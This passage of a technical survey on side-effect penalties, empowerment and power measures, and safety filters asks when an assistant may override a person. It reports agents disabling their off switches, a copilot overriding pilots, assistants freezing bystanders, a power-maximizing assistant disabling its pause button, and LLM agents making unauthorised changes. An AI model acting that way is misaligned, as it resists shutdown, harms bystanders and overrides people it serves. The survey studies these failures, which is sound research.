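| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
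| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The relative reachability agent here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If so, whether an agent counts states or goals matters less in these worlds than which baseline it uses and whether it counts gains.

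In the off-switch world, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. An agent that is off can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch makes every auxiliary goal more attainable than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone is therefore zero. A penalty on changes in either direction is large, because staying on changes the value of nearly every goal. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Their agents disabled the switch under loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under versions that counted changes in both directions.

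The simulation matters because when AUP values idling for one step, it counts the agent's ability to disable the switch on the next. A one-step comparison therefore shows hardly any difference between idling and disabling. In Turner and colleagues' example, the only auxiliary goal is staying on. At the discount factor used in their experiments, 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under the one-step comparison and 250 when disabling is compared with actual shutdown.

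Counting gains has a cost, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, because it also discourages the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

### Random goals and SafeLife

The auxiliary goals in these experiments were random, each assigning an arbitrary number to every state without reference to crates or people. The default was 30 goals, but Turner and colleagues found that "merely *five* sufficed". They explain that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Wedging a crate in a corner gets in the way of most things an agent might do, including whatever the designer intended, so it will change the values of almost any sample of goals. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for an option-preserving assistant, because it suggests that an assistant could protect what someone wants without finding out what that is.

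But these worlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to big, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and it can easily destroy green patterns that don't affect its points. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed if left alone.

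Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with just one auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it had seen into a single number, and used that number as the goal. This table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same standard algorithm without the penalty:

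| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state, a cruder measure, did less damage than one using AUP in two of the three static tasks but earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP did better there because it only slightly penalizes changes that the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate that it can put back.

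It's less clear why AUP worked. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues, since more goals had helped in the small worlds. They also suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards but has nothing to do with keeping options open. And they tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in. (Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving altogether. *RLVP* (2026) describes a related "inaction trap", in which agents trained on penalties alone never complete a task.)

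### What the baseline does to an override

These agents were all deciding how to do their own jobs. An assistant that may override someone also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline has larger consequences in that case.

Suppose a person reaches for the last piece of sushi, and the assistant follows the trigger rule with the starting state as its baseline. Eating the sushi closes every option that involves having it, so the rule lets the assistant intervene. The limit rule doesn't protect her, because she loses no options if the assistant moves the plate to a high shelf and she can still fetch it. An assistant bound by both rules may therefore take the sushi away from her. It may also stop her from getting a haircut, posting a letter or spending money, because each of these permanently closes some option.

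Relative reachability doesn't make these losses small. If every state of the rest of the world can occur either with the sushi or without it, eating the sushi puts half of all states out of reach, a fall of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for crossing the bridge. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states much more than others. Weights could separate the sushi from the bridge, but the assistant would then need to know what matters to people, and counting options was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

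With the stepwise baseline, the assistant compares what happens if it acts with what happens if it does nothing for a step. If it does nothing, the person eats the sushi, so her eating it never counts as a loss. This baseline measures only the effects of the assistant's action, so it suits the limit rule, which is about the assistant's override. It can't supply a trigger rule, because that requires evaluating the person's act, which is already part of the baseline.

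The table of four cases at the bridge measured losses against the options the walker had before either she or the assistant acted, and a different baseline can change the result. Suppose she is walking onto the bridge and the assistant picks her up and carries her across. She loses three places compared with her earlier options, so the limit rule forbids the override, but she loses none compared with what would have happened anyway. The second answer seems right as far as options go, since she was already crossing, though she may well object to being carried.

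It also matters whether the measure counts gains. Suppose the walker is about to cross and the assistant holds her back once. She can then reach five places, instead of the two she would have been left with if the assistant had done nothing. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty, while one that counts changes in both directions gives a penalty of 0.6 for the three places she gained. The second measure would give the same penalty if the assistant shoved her across while she was standing still. Counting gains kept the agents in these experiments from disabling their off switches, but it would also make an assistant as reluctant to rescue someone as to strand them.

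### The future-task method

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the penalty from a simple assumption instead of choosing its parts by hand. They argue that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same world. So the agent receives an extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown next task from where the current one ends. The next task is to reach some goal state, and in their version every state is equally likely to be the goal. A goal N steps away contributes γᴺ. The return rule is the special case in which the only possible next task is to go back to the start.

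By itself, this reward leads to interference, since an agent that might later want the sushi has a reason to save it. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent, which follows a baseline policy such as doing nothing while the real agent works. Both then set out for the same goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. If they are N and N′ steps away, the goal contributes

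γ^max(N, N′)

The real agent gains nothing from being closer to a goal than the reference agent, or from keeping within reach a goal that the reference agent has lost. At the bridge, with γ = 0.9, a walker who stays at Junction scores an average of 0.902 over the five places. A walker who crosses, with a reference walker still at Junction, scores 0.342. The difference, 0.56, equals the discounted fall in relative reachability because, as the 2020 paper shows, the two methods create the same incentives whenever outcomes don't depend on chance.

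The paper also defines interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if it could do better than the baseline policy once the task reward is removed and only the extra reward is left. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the future-task method with a reference agent never creates this incentive in a world without chance. Worlds with chance are harder. If a person who sometimes comes into the room knocks over a vase in 10% of cases, the agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. It would need to know which kind of case it was in, and the researchers don't see how to arrange that outside a simulator.

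In the grid worlds, the exact version of the method avoided every side effect without touching the sushi. An agent whose extra reward was only for being able to return to the start did much worse in a puzzle where two boxes stood in the way of two coins it had to collect. Picking up a coin is irreversible, so this agent lost its extra reward whatever it did, and it wedged both boxes against walls to save time. The future-task agent went around the boxes. The exact method ran out of memory on a version with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle that version but still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

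The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and a rollout, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so it has no reason to shut the door. It would have a reason with an inaction baseline that runs from the start.

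An assistant that overrides people would have the same problem. If it locks a gate to keep the walker off the bridge, the penalty under the stepwise baseline applies only once, at the moment of locking. From then on the locked gate is the default, so the assistant has no reason to unlock it, and an override that should have lasted a minute could continue indefinitely.

Returning to the inaction baseline brings back the agent that smashes the vase it has just rescued. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the task reward should prevent this, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase stays safe and not just for lifting it off the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a survey of these methods, identifies three problems with that answer. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore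 other damage. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. The survey concludes that offsetting is still unsolved, and that solving it requires a baseline that allows the agent to shut the door but not to smash the vase.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2018, using the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

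Lindner and colleagues add the case of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't help, because the car was already moving when the agent's part began. An assistant that has overridden someone at the controls is in the same situation. Letting go would then take away every option the person has, so almost any manoeuvre looks good by comparison. The limit rule therefore permits nearly everything when the person most needs its protection.

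A better baseline for driving would be to follow the road, but as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it's hard to define such a baseline without referring to the particular task. For overrides, another possible baseline is what the person would have done if the assistant had not stepped in. That works for a driver who is awake and steering, but not for one who has fainted, because the baseline would then be a crash.

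The survey's other objections are about the penalty itself:

- In a chaotic world, almost any action changes almost everything. The penalty is then large for every action, and the designer may find that one setting of λ makes the agent do nothing and the next one down makes it dangerous.
- Size and harm can come apart. If an agent runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste, it may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.
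- A rollout in which the agent does nothing after its first move misjudges anything that takes several moves. A jump looks terrible if the simulation never lets the agent land.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system could treat a high penalty as a signal to ask a human, instead of subtracting it from the reward. This would suit an assistant well. At the bridge, the assistant would tell the walker that the bridge will collapse and ask whether she still wants to cross. It would be intervening without overriding her, and a poor measure of lost options does much less harm when it can only trigger a question.

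### Later uses

Recent work has mostly kept the form of these penalties and changed what goes into them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't see the whole state of the world and makes it the fourth of five ranked objectives. Deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth come before it, and the task comes last. The off switch has its own objective, so Nayebi doesn't rely on AUP to protect it. The ranking also means that the task reward can't outweigh a significant impact, which gives up much of the flexibility that made a penalty attractive for tasks like making an omelette. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, which on a moving sushi belt would again count other people's changes against the agent.

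*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes its agent only for negative changes, the combination that failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the AUP penalty but let any scoring function replace the auxiliary goals, and they adjust λ as the agent runs to keep the rate of bad outcomes below a chosen level. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for harm compared with a reference action, so a treatment with good average results loses value if it leaves many patients worse off than the alternative would have. This method still needs a baseline, but it measures harm directly instead of counting options.

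One recent test of language-model agents uses no baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and defined a side effect as any change the user hadn't authorised. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked, for example when two emails matched the description of the one to forward. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since been replaced by newer ones. Authorisation is easier to check than reachability, because the tester can write down in advance which changes the request covers. But it can't be used to decide when an assistant should override someone, because nobody asks for an override, so every override would count as a violation.

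The experiments with relative reachability, AUP and future tasks measured what the agent could reach, not what a person could. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points this out for AUP and the future-task method. The bridge calculations above used the walker's options instead. By the original measures, an assistant that locks someone in a room and keeps the key has lost no options.

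## Whose options: the machine's reach or the person's

Suppose the walker is at Home, and the assistant locks the door from outside and keeps the key. Undiscounted relative reachability, calculated for the assistant, does not fall, because the assistant can still reach every state it could before by unlocking the door first. The AUP penalty is also small, since unlocking the door delays the assistant's auxiliary goals by at most one step. But calculated for the walker, relative reachability falls by 0.8, because she could reach five places before and can now reach only one.

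The reverse error is also possible. If the assistant gives her the only key, it may not be able to get the key back, so both measures can penalize it for making her freer.

When the goal is to avoid breaking vases, the robot's options are a fair proxy for a person's, since neither can mend a broken vase. The proxy fails when one of them is stronger, knows more or has a key the other lacks.

### What a person can actually do

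Putting the walker into the formulas in place of the assistant isn't enough, because reachability assumes the best possible policy. Her best policy in the locked room may be to take the spare key from under the floorboards, but the key is no use to her if she has never heard of it. To count her options, the assistant needs a model of what she would do if she had a given goal, including her mistakes and false beliefs.

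Heitzig and Potham sketch such a model. Some of the time the person acts from habit, which includes following social norms. Otherwise she is *Boltzmann-rational*: she picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), so she favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. She chooses at random when β is 0 and gets closer to always choosing the action she values most as β grows, and β can vary with the situation. The values depend on her beliefs about what other people will do, which may be wrong.

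The model covers how she would pursue each possible goal, so the assistant still doesn't have to guess which one she has, though it does have to know a good deal about her.

### Empowerment, in bits

An older measure leaves goals out altogether. *Empowerment* is the amount of influence that an agent's actions can have on its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism". The idea comes from communication theory, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry from sender to receiver. Here the world is the channel, the person's actions are the message, and the later state is what arrives:

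𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about where she will end up, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. The difference measures how much her actions determine where she ends up. The maximum runs over every way of choosing actions, p(a).

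At Junction, the walker can stay where she is or go to Home, Town or Far Bank. If she chooses evenly among the four, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will be, and knowing her action removes all of it, so her one-step empowerment is 2 bits. At Far Bank, she can stay or go to Clinic, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If she is locked in at Home, it is 0 bits. Over two steps, she can reach five places from Junction, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, but still only two from Far Bank.

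Now suppose the fog is so thick that she ends up at one of the four places at random, whatever she does. She could still arrive at any of them, but her empowerment is 0, because her actions don't affect where she ends up.

The maximum is used only for the calculation. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, the measure covers how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it does. This makes empowerment a natural measure of options, at least for someone who never makes mistakes.

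### Assistants that try to raise it

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on the ordinary reward plus a weighted term for the person's empowerment. In their first test, heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person, and a robot that could move the blocks didn't know where she wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared this robot with robots that tried to infer her goal from her movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

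| Robot's method | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers goal, with every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When goal inference failed, the robot using it had put a block on the space the person wanted to reach. She then stood beside the block and waited, so the robot had nothing more to learn from. The empowerment robot was slower but always let her through. A short, correct list of goals is therefore better than empowerment, but a wrong or very long list can be much worse.

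In the second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft while sharing the controls with a software copilot that had no access to the landing site's location. Empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations. Participants landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment bonus. Participants reported that the copilot with the bonus made the task easier and gave them more control, but the difference in control ratings wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions.

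The weight on empowerment had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept every landing site available but stopped the craft from landing. Unlike the limit and trigger rules, a reward for options gives the assistant a reason to override someone, and here it overrode pilots who were trying to land.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used a simpler quantity they call *choice*. The basic version counts the states that another agent, the "leader", might be in after a set number of steps. A second version uses the entropy of those states, and a third measures only how unpredictable the leader's next action is. An assistant can estimate these from observation, while Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator.

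In one grid world, a leader wanted an apple behind a door, and the assistant could hold the door open by standing on a switch. It learned to do so if it looked far enough ahead. In another, the apple lay in a dead end. An assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance because a dead end leaves the leader few moves to choose from, but assistants with longer horizons let the leader in. An assistant that looked only one step ahead still did well in two harder games. In a foraging game, it helped the leader about as much as an assistant trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, where three assistants shielded the leader from pursuers, this one-step training worked better than training on the leader's reward, perhaps because it gave feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when something went wrong.

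A weakness of these quantities is that they depend on what the leader is likely to do. A walker who always heads straight for Clinic has zero choice under the entropy version, although nothing prevents her from going Home. In principle, an assistant could raise her score by making her hesitate.

*Effective empowerment* is similar in some ways. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the information that the person's current action carries about a state a random number of steps later, given how she and the assistant actually behave. This definition drops the maximum over all possible ways of acting, which an assistant can't observe. Neural networks estimate effective empowerment from experience. The assistant maximizes its discounted sum over time, so it is also rewarded for steering her towards situations where her actions will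 matter. The method beat earlier ones in a harder version of the blocks test and scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward a Boltzmann-rational person receives, averaged over all the rewards she might care about. The proof assumes that these rewards are spread evenly over the states and that she can reach every state from where she starts. The second assumption fails once she has crossed the bridge. The bound is also only an average, so it can hold even when the assistant serves the actual person poorly.

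### Language models that stop at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants, which often start well and then write a long block of code on a wrong assumption. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant on existing programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point and show the assistant only the part before the cut.
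2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of each possible length of what came next.
3. Take the longest continuation whose probability is still above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Without anyone having to rate its suggestions, the assistant learns to fill in the obvious part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

In simulated tests with a language model playing the programmer, an assistant built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B led to more than twice the share of problems solved with the strongest alternative. Then 18 people compared it with an untrained version of the same model that was limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, without knowing which was which.

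| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

It's hard to say how much of this is due to empowerment. The training procedure relies on the fact that the influence of what the programmer writes next can't exceed the uncertainty about what she will write. It never calculates what she can bring about. Predictable text therefore has little influence, but unpredictable text, such as an odd variable name, can have little influence too. The study does show that, on competition-style problems, these programmers preferred an assistant that said less and stopped sooner.

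Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that take an action for the user when she would predictably take it herself. That seems riskier, because predictability is a poor guide to whether an act closes options. Someone who has just finished writing a resignation letter will very predictably press "send", but she should still take that step herself.

### Influence over things nobody wants

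Empowerment counts all influence equally, whether or not it bears on anything a person might want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example of how badly this can go. A person has three steps and might have any of four goals. The assistant can set up her world so that she can reach any of these goals, or so that she can reach none of them but has a board of seven switches that do nothing except flip.

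With the board, she has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven switches, or none), so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the useful world, she can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, so there are 13 possible histories and her empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment therefore gives her the board.

The example is contrived, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in 1,000 randomly generated one-step worlds. Every outcome in these worlds was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. The researchers ranked the states in each world by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58.

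### Counting goals by how reliably she can reach them

Heitzig and Potham measure that ability directly. For each possible goal *g*, the person's *capability* C(s, g) is the probability that she would attain it from state *s* if she pursued it, discounted for delay:

- C(s, g) = 1 if *s* already satisfies the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended and it doesn't.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

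The expected value uses the model of how she acts, along with the behaviour of the assistant and everybody else. Her *power* combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals. If she can attain any of *k* goals for certain, and no others, each of those goals adds 1 to the sum and her power is log₂ *k* bits. With four such goals, her power is 2 bits.

The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2, a goal with a capability of 0.5 contributes only 0.25. Four such goals add up to 1, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal, which is no choice at all. (With ζ = 1, they would be worth 1 bit.)

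Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. Someone who can pick any of *k* outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks the outcome instead, each goal has a capability of 1/k, and the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2, this is −log₂ k, the negative of the value for full control. The argument is neat, but a designer need not want the symmetry.

In the bridge example, suppose the five places are the goals, the walker makes no mistakes, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. At Junction the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.9² + 0.81² = 4.09, which gives her 2.03 bits. After she crosses, the sum is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81, which gives her 0.86 bits. If an assistant locks her in at Home and never opens the door, she has 0 bits.

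But if the assistant reliably opens the door whenever she asks, her power hardly drops, because the calculation includes the assistant's behaviour. Her freedom then depends on the assistant's promise to open the door. Heitzig and Potham see this as a strength, since an assistant that maximizes her power has a reason to make binding commitments that she can plan around. They also suggest having it assume that it may break down at any time, which would discourage arrangements that leave her helpless without it.

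Including her mistakes and beliefs also has drawbacks. If the assistant estimates that she has only a 0.1 capability of getting to Clinic, that goal adds just 0.01 to the sum, and demolishing the bridge would barely lower it. The goals she finds hardest get the least protection, and an assistant that underestimates her will protect her less than she deserves. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the assistant may also have a reason to deceive people where false beliefs about one another would help them attain more of their goals.

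### Short menus and off switches

A perfect chooser gains from every extra option, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment offers as many as it can. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop at a limited menu. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person wants one item out of *k*. She picks it with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so a longer menu gives her more possible goals but makes her worse at attaining each of them. Her power is greatest at about

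k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

Take someone who is ten times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular wrong one, so that e^β = 10, and let ζ = 2:

| Items on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.72 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 bits |

The best menu has nine items, but with nine items she gets the wrong thing 44% of the time. In general, when ζ = 2, even a person who chooses well enough for the formula to give her a long menu gets what she wants only a little more than half the time at the "best" length, because the formula keeps adding items until her errors outweigh the benefit of having more. Most people would probably prefer a shorter menu, which would need a higher ζ.

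The same method applies to off switches. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working button gives the person one more yes-or-no choice, worth 1 bit. If she presses it, she loses the assistant's help, which in their numerical example reduces her power from 100 bits to 90. The loss lasts until she unpauses the assistant, or is permanent if she destroys it.

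With a discount of 0.99 per step, the assistant leaves the pause button working if the chance that she uses it is below about 1 in 11 at each step. If she has a 5% chance of pausing it at each step, then by Heitzig and Potham's approximate formula it leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that she presses it is below about 0.1%. So the assistant would usually let her pause it but not destroy it, even though it has no built-in goal of surviving. It counts its own help among her options, so the more she relies on it, the more options she loses when it is paused. If she would lose enough, it disables the pause button too.

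This result is uncomfortable for any rule about overrides. The trigger rule would allow the assistant to stop her from pressing the destroy button, because pressing it closes every option that depends on the assistant's help. Whether the limit rule allows the assistant to permanently disable the button depends on how the designer reads the rule. If she may not lose any single option, the assistant can't disable it, because she would lose the option of destroying the assistant. If only her total power matters, the assistant can disable the button and say that her power increased overall.

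Heitzig and Potham propose a constraint of the second kind, as an alternative to having the assistant maximize human power. An action is permissible only if it isn't expected to reduce long-run human power below its present level. This is close to an exact statement of a limit rule, and it would let the assistant serve the user's goals within the constraint. But the constraint applies to total power, so it allows trades, including of one person's power for another's.

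### The person who isn't the user

Everything so far has involved one person and one assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a *bystander*, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant doesn't serve. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet.

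They define *bystander disempowerment* as a difference between two assistants:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each head for a goal, and when one arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers generated 100 layouts of 5 by 5 squares for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one version of each kind to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

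| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Nobody trained these assistants to harm the bystander. Some blocked the way by accident, like one that pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal for the rest of the episode. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistants already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when they calculated the user's empowerment, so they had less reason to use the freeze. Greater ability didn't always mean more harm, because an assistant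 that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

The percentages depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts stuck in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by chance. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, it would count as no loss. The definition also counts any loss, however small. So the figures are weak evidence about how often assistants harm bystanders, but the freezing and the blocked goals are clear cases of harm under almost any baseline.

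One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The equal weighting was also arbitrary, and the method becomes harder to apply as the number of bystanders grows.

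Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power makes it harder to justify sacrificing anyone, because it uses a parameter ξ to give extra weight to those with little power. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each, no gain to three of them can make up for taking the fourth person's last bit. This protects someone from being frozen so that others can walk around more freely, though the designer still has to choose ξ.

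Both override rules, as they stand, protect only the user's options. Suppose the walker starts across the bridge while a second traveller is waiting at Junction to go to Clinic. The assistant picks the walker up, puts her back at Junction and parks itself across the bridge to keep her from crossing. If it moves aside when she insists, she has lost nothing, so the limit rule is satisfied, even if the assistant ignores the second traveller's requests and that traveller can no longer get to Clinic. The trigger rule has the opposite gap, since it doesn't let the assistant stop the walker from padlocking the bridge with a key that only she holds. Doing so would cut off everyone else but close none of her own options.

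Extending the limit rule to bystanders seems right. An assistant that acts without being asked should not strand a third person, and the extension can only make overrides rarer. The rule does have to account for how much a bystander loses, or the assistant could never pull someone out of the road if that briefly blocked the pavement. Extending the trigger rule is much more dangerous. People close one another's options all the time, by booking the last room or taking the last seat, so the assistant would have an excuse to override its user almost every hour.

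## Safe-set controllers: overriding only at the edge of danger

A designer who wants to count everything a person could still do must choose how to weight the options, what baseline to use and whose options matter. Control engineers usually solve a narrower problem. They name one outcome that must never happen, such as a crash, and work out how long someone can carry on before it becomes unavoidable. They use this to build a *safety filter*, a controller that lets a person's commands through unless they would take the system out of the *safe set*. The safe set contains the states from which it is still possible to avoid failure indefinitely.

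### The last moment to brake

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, apply the method to a racing car. The designer first defines a margin g(x) for every state x. The *failure set* contains every state with a negative margin. Their margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. The *safety value function* extends this to the future:

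V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here u is a control input (steering, throttle and brake) and f(x, u) is the state that follows. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on, assuming the safest possible driving. The safe set contains every state where V(x) is at least 0. V(x) depends only on the worst moment, whereas an ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the standard method for solving the equation across all states.

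A driver on a narrow road is heading for a fallen tree at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Her brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s², so she needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If the tree is 60 m away, V is 35 m, the gap that would be left if she braked as hard as possible. At 25 m, V is 0. At 24 m, V is −1 m, and she is going to hit the tree, even though the car is undamaged and nothing may feel wrong. A filter therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, well before the failure.

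### Two ways of intervening

A *last-resort filter* does nothing until the car reaches that edge, then takes over completely:

- If V(x) > 0, use the driver's input.
- Otherwise, use the fallback, which is the input u with the highest Q(x, u).

Q(x, u) is the safety value of applying input u now and driving as safely as possible afterwards. The driver can keep her foot on the accelerator until she is 25 m from the tree. Then the filter brakes as hard as it can, whatever she is doing with the pedals. No other filter based on the same safe set intervenes later, but this one takes over abruptly and without regard to what she was trying to do.

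The alternative is to make smaller corrections earlier, using a *control barrier function*. This is a function h(x) that is negative in every failure state, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

h(next state) − h(x) ≥ −α × h(x), with α above 0 and at most 1

If α is 0.3, h can lose at most 30% of its value in one step, so it may approach zero but never drops below it. There must always be some input that satisfies the limit. Barrier functions that engineers design by hand often protect a smaller set than necessary. Oh and colleagues prove that V itself qualifies, and their filter solves this problem at every step:

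choose the u closest to the driver's input for which Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

Here γ is 1 − α. If the driver's own input passes the test, the filter changes nothing. The table compares the two filters for a driver who doesn't brake, with γ = 0.7 and ten steps per second. Each row assumes she is still driving at 20 m/s at that point.

| Distance to tree | V | Braking by last-resort filter | Braking by minimal-correction filter |
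|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | None | None |
| 30 m | 5 m | None | 2.0 m/s² |
| 27 m | 2 m | None | 5.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The minimal-correction filter starts braking about 32 m from the tree. With γ = 0.9, it would start at 45 m and brake more gently, and with γ = 0 it would not brake until 27 m. Braking earlier takes away some of the driver's freedom sooner, but the ride is smoother and the car still responds to her.

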